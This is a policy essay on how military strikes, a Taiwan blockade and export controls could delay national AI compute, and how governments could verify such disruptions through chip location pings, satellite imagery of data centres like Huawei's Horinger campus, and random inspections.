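On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, an industry body cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, described this as the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS runs work for the American military there. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

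The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. AWS groups its data centres into separate zones so that if one fails, the others can take over, but in the UAE it lost two of its three zones. Several large banks, two payment companies and the taxi service Careem reported disruption, but customers elsewhere noticed little. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) contrasts this with earlier AWS software faults, which caused outages around the world.

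Two days after the strikes, AWS reported progress on recovery in the UAE, but this proved too hopeful. A second site in Bahrain was damaged in April, and in September AWS said that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Bahrain region was effectively offline. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage there had spread across several zones and exceeded what the services were designed to withstand. By late October, almost eight months after the first strikes, Amazon was still replacing equipment in the UAE and did not expect to give another update on Bahrain until early 2027.

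Iranian media also reported a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April. Dubai's government called the report fake news and said nobody had attempted an attack, according to ABP Live's *Did Iran Target Oracle’s Dubai Data Center?* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Iran Claims Oracle Strike in UAE as Dubai Attack Fears Escalate* found no independent confirmation of damage, and Oracle had not confirmed any. Epoch AI nevertheless listed Oracle among the companies hit a week later. The Iranian and Dubai governments both had reasons to distort the facts, so the strike is best treated as unproven.

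The Gulf strikes had almost no direct effect on AI because the damaged sites were not AI data centres. Amazon also planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, mostly far from Iran. It could leave a ruined site offline for most of a year and still end the year with far more computing capacity than it started with. This fits the strike model, in which a country makes up its losses by building new data centres rather than repairing old ones.

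EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that construction on more than $100 billion of large Gulf projects has generally continued, although insurance costs have risen sharply. Stargate UAE, a $30 billion campus for OpenAI and its partners, was due to open its first 200 megawatts by the end of the year, and Microsoft announced plans in September to invest more than $10 billion in the region by 2030. But Tahir Gok, a digital infrastructure consultant, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become warier of committing more money.

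The war also changed plans for new data centres. The UAE is revising its plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus, one of the largest outside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). One option is to spread the campus across the country instead of using a single site. Oracle is adding data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia but prefers not to reveal all their locations. An Oracle executive says in The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) that customers now ask whether they can move their systems to another country in an emergency.

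Such precautions cost money. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told EnterpriseAM that data centres are hard to protect against drones and that protection makes them less profitable. Before the war he opposed building American AI data centres in the Gulf, so he is not neutral, but few people in the industry would dispute that protection is expensive. Even if an attacker never struck again, the need for protection would raise the cost of every later data centre in the region.

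This only partly supports the model's assumption about funding. Builders carried on, but the attack hit only a handful of sites, and they had the backing of rich governments and enormous demand for compute. The US government also helped in July by letting two Emirati companies buy advanced chips without a licence until April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Nobody knows whether investors would stay as calm if an attack destroyed most of a country's AI compute, or if strikes came every month. The assumption may yet face a harder test in the Gulf, because in October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened governments and investors that provide AI companies with money, land or energy.

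If investors had left the Gulf, they might have spent their money elsewhere. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres. If none of those had been built, in the Gulf or anywhere else, growth in the world's compute would have been delayed by about six weeks. Epoch AI thought the loss of Gulf investment in AI companies could matter more, but even that investment is only tens of billions of dollars a year, while the industry's capital spending may soon exceed a trillion.

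### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Iran attacked the data centres of companies whose government was already at war with it. The hard question for the theory of mutual sabotage is whether a government would do this in peacetime. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think the saboteur might decide not to attack. The 2018 American nuclear policy review said that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be more provocative. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination than nuclear war. If the American government expects them to make that choice, their threat of sabotage will not restrain it.

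Wildeford and Delaney also compare the theory with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and retaliation is almost certain to cause terrible damage. AI advances in small steps, so no single step clearly calls for an attack, and a destroyed data centre can be rebuilt. They suggest that the United States could instead harden its AI projects against sabotage and promise severe retaliation for any that occurs. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than a badly coordinated system of mutual threats.

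Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the nuclear comparison is misleading. The saboteur in their theory strikes first, to stop a project it considers dangerous, so it does not need to survive an attack and retaliate. The target does not need to know who was responsible either, because the prospect of losing the project is enough to discourage it. They add that most of the escalation risks come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. That is a fair answer to anyone who compares their plan with a peaceful world, but it does not explain why China would risk nuclear war. The essay also relies heavily on the idea that norms will change once governments understand what is at stake.

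*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. In war games that its author attended, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and neither side had to give up. A state that thinks superintelligence will bring permanent security may accept a delay, so to make it stop, the saboteur would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MIRI thinks such threats are more likely to lead to war.

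The strike model supports MIRI on this point. It also agrees with *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which concludes that deterrence would slow AI down but is unlikely to halt it permanently. Both essays predate the model and so were not based on it, but they rely on much the same reasoning about rebuilding and dispersal.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this. They say that deterrence can be useful without preventing superintelligence, because it pushes a determined rival to spend money on protection, avoid the riskiest methods and reveal its intentions. They hope for some years of restraint in which governments could agree on inspections. A delay of one to three years would be useful for this if the governments were still on speaking terms after the attack. According to the strike model's essay, they probably would not be, and the victim would likely move its best projects into protected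 sites under military control, where safety might get less attention.

The size of the leader's lead matters as much as the length of the delay. China's best models are about three months behind the best American models on public sale. An attack that set the United States back by a year would put China in first place if China escaped retaliation. If the United States struck back in kind, both would lose time and the order might stay the same. The prospect of losing first place could deter the leader even though no attack could stop it for good, so the case for the theory is stronger than the total delay suggests. But this deterrent works only if the attacker can protect its own compute, and the model suggests that China would fare worse in an exchange of attacks.

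Attacks on chip production work best early, when few leaders would believe that the danger justified them. Hendrycks and Khoja want to respond when AI systems take over AI research, which they expect to leave months or years to act before superintelligence. By then, according to the strike model, losing chip factories alone would hardly matter, and even the largest attacks would gain at most three years. MIRI would therefore set the limits much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the building of very large data centres. That would make a response more effective, but governments would have to threaten force over activities that nearly everyone now considers ordinary business.

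Milder sabotage would avoid some of these dangers if it worked, but *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage. Governments could then threaten only open military force, which the paper argues is dangerously unstable.

The US government has not settled how it would respond to such attacks on American AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, still describes the lack of a strategy for deterring them as a significant gap. It recommends a detailed secret plan for officials and a shorter, vaguer public statement for adversaries.

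### What a blockade of Taiwan would do

China could blockade Taiwan to cut off America's chip supply without attacking the United States. Taiwan's chip industry was long thought to protect the island, because China needed the chips too. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that American export controls have weakened this protection. China loses less by stopping production at Taiwan's factories if it can already buy less from them.

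The opportunity may not last, because TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona, although these still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging when Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote. They thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. They did not predict a war over chips, because they thought politics would matter most to Beijing and that it had reasons to wait, including a weak economy, doubts about its armed forces and perhaps a belief that Silicon Valley exaggerates what AI will do.

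If a blockade removed 90% of new American chips, the United States would be about ten months behind where it would otherwise have been after one year, and 18 months behind after two. It would keep its existing compute, roughly seven times China's. Chinese factories will add about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At that rate they would need more than a decade to match the American stock of late 2025, so a blockade would give China time to catch up but would not put it ahead.

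China would also lose chips, because TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's best processors, including those smuggled into China and those that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong would become much more valuable.

A blockade could also stop chip factories without an attack on them. Taiwan gets 30% to 40% of its electricity from natural gas, which arrives by sea. TSMC uses about 8% of the island's power, and Epoch AI expects the government to supply chipmakers before other industries in a shortage. That might keep production going through a partial blockade, just as chipmakers got through the helium shortage by outbidding other users. A long, complete blockade would exhaust other fuels and materials too.

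The American government might respond by concentrating the country's chips in the leading laboratory. In the earlier example, this would raise the laboratory's research compute from 9.5% of the national total to 90%. The increase equals about two and a half years of normal growth, so a blockade shorter than that would leave the laboratory with more compute than it would otherwise have had. The essay presenting the strike model describes this as a plausible way for Beijing to miscalculate.

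Unlike bombing, a blockade leaves the factories standing, so Beijing could offer to lift it in return for concessions. But a blockade might soon lead to fighting over Taiwan, and Delaney points out that attacks on data centres in the United States would then seem much less outlandish.

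## How a government could verify that a disruption is working

To decide whether to tighten, keep or lift a restriction on a rival's chips, a government needs to know how many fewer chips the rival received, how much this reduced its computing capacity, and whether its AI is advancing more slowly. One of these effects doesn't guarantee the next. A country that loses half its chip imports can draw on a stockpile for a year, and even if it has only half as many chips to use, it can still keep its best laboratory fully supplied.

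Export-control specialists use the word "verification" more narrowly. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* defines it as obtaining information that shows, with high confidence, whether someone has violated the controls. That means finding out where the chips are, who has access to them and what they are used for. A government could learn all of this and still not know how much it had delayed its rival, because the rival might also be making its own chips.

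### Whether fewer chips arrive

Company accounts are a good way to tell when a cut in supply took effect. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, after the US government had stopped exports of the H20 chip to China, Nvidia's H20 sales dropped by $4 billion and it sold none in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* notes that Nvidia's next annual report described the company as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. These statements deserve more trust than most because Nvidia could face prosecution for misleading its investors. A Huawei executive quoted by Geopolitechs claimed at about the same time that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs, but he faced no such risk.

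Accounts show who bought the chips, but the chips may have ended up with someone else. Nvidia sold about $650 million worth of H20s to customers outside China in the same quarter, and its accounts could not show whether any of those chips were later sent elsewhere. A smuggled chip usually appears in the accounts as an ordinary sale to a third country. Indictments and customs records provide only some of the missing information, so estimates of smuggling range widely.

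American officials have also hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI chips, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can prove that a smuggling route exists. But officials put trackers in shipments they already suspect, so they can't use the diversion rate among tracked shipments to estimate the rate among all shipments.

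Recruitment and planning records give earlier warning. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that DeepSeek advertised for a data-centre engineer in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, and that analysts took this as a hint that it would build there. But such records show what a company hopes to build, and a country that is short of chips may still keep building data centres.

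### Chip location checks and the Chip Security Act

If exported chips regularly reported their location, governments would have to guess much less about smuggling. The most promising method is a ping, in which a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be no more than 200 kilometres away. Slow networks can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a fast reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur rules out Shanghai.

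Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, compared pings with satellite positioning, video calls, inventory software and several other methods of tracking chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner), an interview with one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, explains that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections qualified. The researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET recommends using pings with a small number of inspections.

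Pings depend on each chip proving its identity with a secret key. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone who has the chip might be able to extract the key. They propose recognising each chip by the peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

The American chip industry long questioned whether tracking chips would work. In March 2026 its trade association called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives had privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States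 to install software that can locate its chips for government audits.

Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records that a House committee approved the act by 42 votes to 0 in March. On 3 December the last of the congressional leaders whose consent it needed agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed that bill, although it has passed one every year for half a century.

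The March version gave the department up to a year to do this and let it choose among several methods, including periodic audits. Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal training, rightly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that operators who expect an audit can move chips before the auditors arrive. She wants inspections to be random or at very short notice.

If the rule took effect at the end of 2027 and exports kept growing 2.5-fold a year, tracked chips would make up about 60% of exported compute a year later, enough to change the smuggling estimates. At present, analysts multiply the known cases by a guess about how many remain hidden. If 97% of tracked chips sent replies from their expected locations, at most 3% could have been diverted, unless smugglers had forged replies. The true figure would be lower, because some of the chips that sent no reply would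 be broken or switched off. But no American rule can track the chips that China makes itself, which ChinaTalk counted as half of the compute inside the country.

### What satellites revealed at Horinger

Outsiders can also look for the data centres where chips end up. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much they can learn without permission.

Epoch AI began by counting and measuring the cooling equipment in satellite pictures. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power the chips can draw. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the result as 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of them in operation. The ratings of the campus's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts) are similar.

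A data centre typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Dividing 286 megawatts by 1.3 gives 220 megawatts for the equipment in all four buildings, close to the 216 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* forecasts once the fourth opens. The three working buildings account for 170 megawatts.

Power use alone isn't enough to count the chips. Epoch AI used Huawei's disclosures and sales to work out which chips were probably inside, and estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. A 910C has about 76% of the speed of an H100, so the campus has roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents.

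The pictures also show when each building started operating. A satellite photographs different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a coloured smear. Epoch AI looked for these smears, for water vapour above the cooling towers and for parked cars. In March 2026 one building had cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. By 12 May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. For a building not yet in use, Epoch AI relied on a local government notice of completion and allowed three more months to install the servers.

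The estimate could still be badly wrong in two ways. Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so 170 megawatts would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents if the buildings were filled with smuggled Nvidia chips instead. Epoch AI also assumed that 76% of the racks were occupied, a rate reported for the whole Horinger district. The campus would have 53,000 H100-equivalents if half the racks were occupied and 107,000 if all of them were. A shortage of chips would first show up as empty racks, which satellites can't see.

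### From one campus to a whole country

The Horinger campus's 81,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of the 2.7 million that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use in early 2026. If the true figure for the campus were twice as high, the national total would rise by only 3%, which is small compared with that estimate's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. An analyst would need to measure about 17 campuses of this size to cover half of China's compute.

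The campus is a poor guide to the trend as well. Its compute more than quadrupled between June 2025 and August 2026, from 19,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, because two large buildings opened within three months of each other. Anyone who watched only Horinger would have concluded that American controls were having no effect, while a comparison with the largest American site would have led them to conclude that the controls were working. Horinger has 7% as much compute as that site, and the compute of the largest data centre recorded by Epoch AI doubles every seven months. At that rate, even if Horinger grows to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028 as planned, it would have only about 2% as much compute as the largest site.

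Adding up the power capacity of every data centre in a country would also be a poor way to estimate its AI compute. China has about 24 gigawatts of operating data-centre capacity and the United States 56, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). China therefore has 43% of the US power capacity, but only about 14% of the compute, because many data centres do other work and the Chinese ones have fewer and weaker AI chips.

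A government could also estimate China's computing power from official Chinese figures. Trivium China (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia had 277 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) of AI compute in May 2026, about 17% of the national total, which implies roughly 1,630 exaflops for the whole country. If the officials count 16-bit operations, as they usually do, an H100 provides about a thousandth of an exaflop, so China had the equivalent of around 1.6 million H100s. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China was 1.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, though local officials may exaggerate and probably leave out some smuggled chips.

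Companies exaggerate too. In August Envision, a Chinese energy company, announced that its campus in Ulanqab had begun operating, with a planned capacity of two gigawatts and room for a million AI chips. When SemiAnalysis visited in September, Envision had built the first 120 megawatts of a planned 800, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. In the United States, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but satellite images showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements.

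New designs may make the images harder to read. The Envision campus, for example, cools its servers without the central chillers that analysts usually measure. Ownership is also often unclear. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site with 123,000 H100-equivalents, 1.5 times the size of Horinger, but says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips. For a government that wants to slow one particular laboratory, that uncertainty matters more than an error of a few megawatts in a site's estimated power.

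Small sites are even harder to monitor. At Horinger's power use, a thousand chips and their cooling need about two megawatts, no more than many factories use. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China already had 633 large data centres in 2023, so a few rooms of AI chips could easily go unnoticed among them. Hiding a tenth of the country's compute this way would take about 270 sites with a thousand H100-equivalents each. These sites could serve customers or run experiments, but would be awkward to use for one very large training run. Outsiders are therefore more likely to notice a cut in a country's largest clusters than a cut of the same size spread across small ones.

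Power readings might help show what a known site is doing, because a training run draws a lot of power steadily for weeks. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But the operators in those tests cooperated, and nobody has measured how often power readings alone would mistake other heavy computing for AI training.

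Installed chips may also sit idle much of the time. Tencent estimated that Chinese computing centres use their AI chips less than 30% of the time on average, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). A country with so many idle chips could lose some of them and do as much computing as before, if it managed the rest better. The loss would then not slow its AI programme at first.

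### Whether progress has slowed

The gap between the target's best published models and the leader's is a poor measure of whether a chip restriction is working, because too many other things affect it.

Distillation, in which Chinese laboratories copy American models, is the largest of the other factors that could change America's lead. IFP calculated that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute should give it a lead of about 13 months, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). The actual lead was about six and a half months, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation. If American companies stopped distillation completely, the lead could double even if China lost no chips. A government that had tightened chip controls in the same month might then wrongly credit the controls.

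The measured lag also depends on when models are released. Suppose a laboratory publishes a major model every six months, and each new one matches what the leader had five months earlier. The measured lag is five months on the day of release and almost 11 on the day before the next one. The swings are smaller when several laboratories release models at different times, but they can still hide a delay of a few months. A company also looks further behind than it is if it doesn't release its best model.

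The size of the measured gap also depends on the test. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and the best Chinese one scored 1,464. On Arena's scale, that means people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The gap was far wider on the cybersecurity tests that the British and American institutes ran in July.

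A laboratory can also protect its research by serving fewer customers. If customers use 37% of its compute, as in the strike model, it could lose that share of its chips, cut off its customers and do as much research as before. Its next model would arrive on time, and anyone judging by benchmarks would see no effect, but prices would rise, usage limits would tighten and waits for access would lengthen. Better algorithms also hide a loss, because the laboratory gets more out of the chips it still has.

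### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Nobody can observe how a programme would have grown without the disruption, so measuring the delay requires an estimate of that growth, called a counterfactual. The result depends heavily on this estimate. Suppose a country's compute grows from 100 units to 175 in the year after a disruption. If it would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold, the disruption has delayed it by almost five months. If it would have tripled, the delay is about six months, and if it would have doubled, just over two.

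To estimate how fast a country's AI compute would have grown without the cut, an analyst can start with its growth before the cut. The analyst should use a period before buyers expected the cut, because stockpiling makes earlier growth look faster than it was. Chinese companies, for example, stockpiled memory before the controls of December 2024. Growth after the cut gives only a lower limit, provided that the cut did reduce supply. China reported 788 exaflops of AI compute in June 2025, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*, and the figure implied for May 2026 is 1,630 exaflops, which is growth of about 2.2-fold a year. China was under the controls during this period, so its compute would presumably have grown faster without them.

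The next step is to allow for changes that would have affected the country anyway, such as the surge in demand for AI since 2022. Economists often do this by comparing the country with a group of others that faced the same changes without the restriction, weighted so that their combined growth matches the target's before the restriction began. China has no good match. The United States is the only country with a larger AI industry, and the controls affect it too, since some of the chips China can't buy go to American companies. Comparing the two countries therefore overstates what China lost.

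The analyst then has to ask what else would have held the country back. Chinese developers had plenty of electricity and were building data centres quickly, so power and space probably would not have kept them from using more chips. The worldwide shortage of memory might have. Beijing's own policy matters most. It left about 600,000 approved H200s waiting in Hong Kong, so Beijing would not have let Chinese companies buy all the chips they wanted even if Washington had lifted its limits.

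No single counterfactual is likely to be right, so it is better to try several and see which conclusions hold in all of them. Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will stay far behind Nvidia held up in this kind of test, even assuming an implausible amount of smuggled memory.

### Whether rivals can see enough to threaten sabotage

Proponents of mutual sabotage expect more from verification than export-control officials do, because their plan requires a rival to recognise that a project is close to superintelligence, attack it in time and leave ordinary data centres alone. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, thinks governments can't observe AI projects well enough to do this.

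His first reason is that chips and data centres are poor signs of progress. A new algorithm could matter just as much, and satellites could not detect it. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though they were watching China's chip supply closely. He also expects progress to come in bursts that intelligence agencies may be too slow to follow, and to be spread over many laboratories and sites. More spying might not help, because the same spies could steal the research, so the other side would have reason to treat any spying as an attack.

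Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. A government might see China stockpiling chips for a public cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and bomb the stockpile. Or it might miss a real superintelligence project. Each side would know that the other could make these mistakes, and might decide to attack first.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to develop ways of telling dangerous AI projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks data centres that merely run consumer services. They think espionage against AI projects is relatively easy. That is plausible for American laboratories, whose security even Arnold calls shockingly lax. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect AI to help with inspections in the distant future, when development may need fewer chips or be less centralised. Arnold replies that these tools don't exist yet and may arrive only after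 the danger does.

Horinger supports each side on a different point. Twenty months passed between the clearing of the land and the opening of the first building, so a huge new data centre is unlikely to take a rival by surprise. But satellite pictures look the same whether the chips inside are used to answer shoppers' questions or to design more advanced AI systems. A laboratory could therefore hand its research over to AI systems, which is the change Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to respond to, without altering anything visible at the site.

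Arnold's objection is therefore strong against sabotage that depends on timing, but weaker against limits on supply, because a government can set those without knowing how close a rival is to superintelligence. It can also change a misjudged quota the next month, but can't undo a missile strike.

### What a target could show to have pressure lifted

A target that wants relief from the disruption has to support its claims about itself with evidence. It may exaggerate its suffering to win sympathy, or its resilience to persuade the other side that pressure is pointless. Intelligence can expose some false claims, but agreed inspections allow inspectors to see inside the target's facilities.

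*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible system in which governments would keep a register of advanced chips, follow each one from factory to user, identify the customers of large data centres and review records of what the chips had computed. The system is meant to support a worldwide pause on dangerous training runs, but a single country could offer the same evidence in return for a larger quota.

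Inspectors would not need to count every chip. If 5% of the servers on a declared list are missing, a random check of 59 has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

If only 1% of the listed servers are missing, inspectors need to check about 300. That number hardly depends on the length of the list, so a small team could cover a very large data centre. The inspectors would have to choose the servers themselves and run a test on each, because an inspector who only counts boxes can be fooled, as the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest.

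Random checks can show that the declared chips are where they should be, but they can't rule out undeclared ones. For imported chips, inspectors could compare the register with the manufacturers' sales records and ask about any chips missing from the register. For chips the target makes itself, they would also need access to its factories. A target that makes many of its own chips therefore has to reveal more to show that its declaration is complete.

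If a country switched off a large data-centre campus, satellites would show that the fans had stopped. It could also put chips under seal, as nuclear inspectors do with uranium, and let inspectors check later whether the seals had been broken. It would be far harder to show that a working data centre was serving customers and not training a new model. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations, but the counters are designed for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

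Ansari cites an estimate that stronger meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to get into enough data centres. By then, chip production may have spread to more countries, which would make any such system harder to impose. Ansari recommends equipment that reveals tampering, because nobody can build equipment that a government could never break into.

A target may have good reasons to refuse inspections. An attacker could use a list of data centres to decide what to bomb, and after the Gulf strikes Oracle preferred to keep some of its locations secret. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location checks could give Americans a way into Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Inspectors from a neutral country, or a system that reports only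 whether a chip is inside an agreed area, might make verification more acceptable.

The disruptor also has to make a credible offer. If it says only that it wants to stay ahead, no inspection can satisfy it, and the target gains nothing by cooperating. The disruptor could instead promise a fixed number of extra chips for each campus that passes inspection, and deliver them in small batches so that either side could stop without losing much. Bombing would probably end the inspections, as it did in Iran.

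### Judging one imagined cut

Suppose a country has one million H100-equivalents, and its suppliers agree to halve its purchases. A year later, the suppliers want to know what they have achieved. The figures below are invented, but their error ranges are about as wide as those in the real estimates. Each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

| Evidence after one year | Best estimate | 90% range |
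|---|---|---|
| Stock, from company accounts and customs data, with an allowance for smuggling | 1.8 million | 1.5 to 2.25 million |
| Stock, from satellite images, with an allowance for undiscovered sites | 2.0 million | 1.4 to 2.8 million |
| Stock without the cut, from earlier growth | 2.45 million | 2 to 3 million |
| Growth in the lag of the country's best published models | 2 months | 4 months shorter to 8 months longer |

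The more precise of the two estimates of the actual stock should count for more. The usual rule weights each estimate by one over the square of the width of its range, measured here on a logarithmic scale. This gives the accounts about three quarters of the weight and the images one quarter. The combined estimate is 1.9 million, with a range of 1.6 to 2.2 million. The images hardly change the estimate, but they make a very large hidden supply less likely. If both methods missed the same smuggled chips, the true range would be wider.

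The country is about three and a half months behind by the usual delay formula (1 − ln(1.9) / ln(2.45) years), with a range from zero to a little over six months. There is about a 95% chance that it has less compute than it would have had without the disruption. But it seems to have received about 60% of its normal purchases instead of the intended 50%, so some chips are probably getting through.

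The effect on the country's models is much less certain. If algorithms would normally improve threefold a year, the long-run delay in capability could range from one and a half months to the full three and a half, depending on how much the shortage of chips slows research. The published models are two months further behind than before, which is consistent with any delay in that range and also with no effect.

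If inspectors could count every chip, they would narrow the estimated delay in compute to between one and five months. They could not narrow it further because they would still not know how fast the country's compute would have grown without the disruption. The suppliers would learn about as much from a better estimate of that growth, which they could make without anyone's permission.

The government's next step depends on how long a delay it wanted. If any delay was enough, it can probably leave the quota as it is. If it wanted six months, there is only about a 7% chance that it has achieved that, and it should look for the leak before cutting the quota again.
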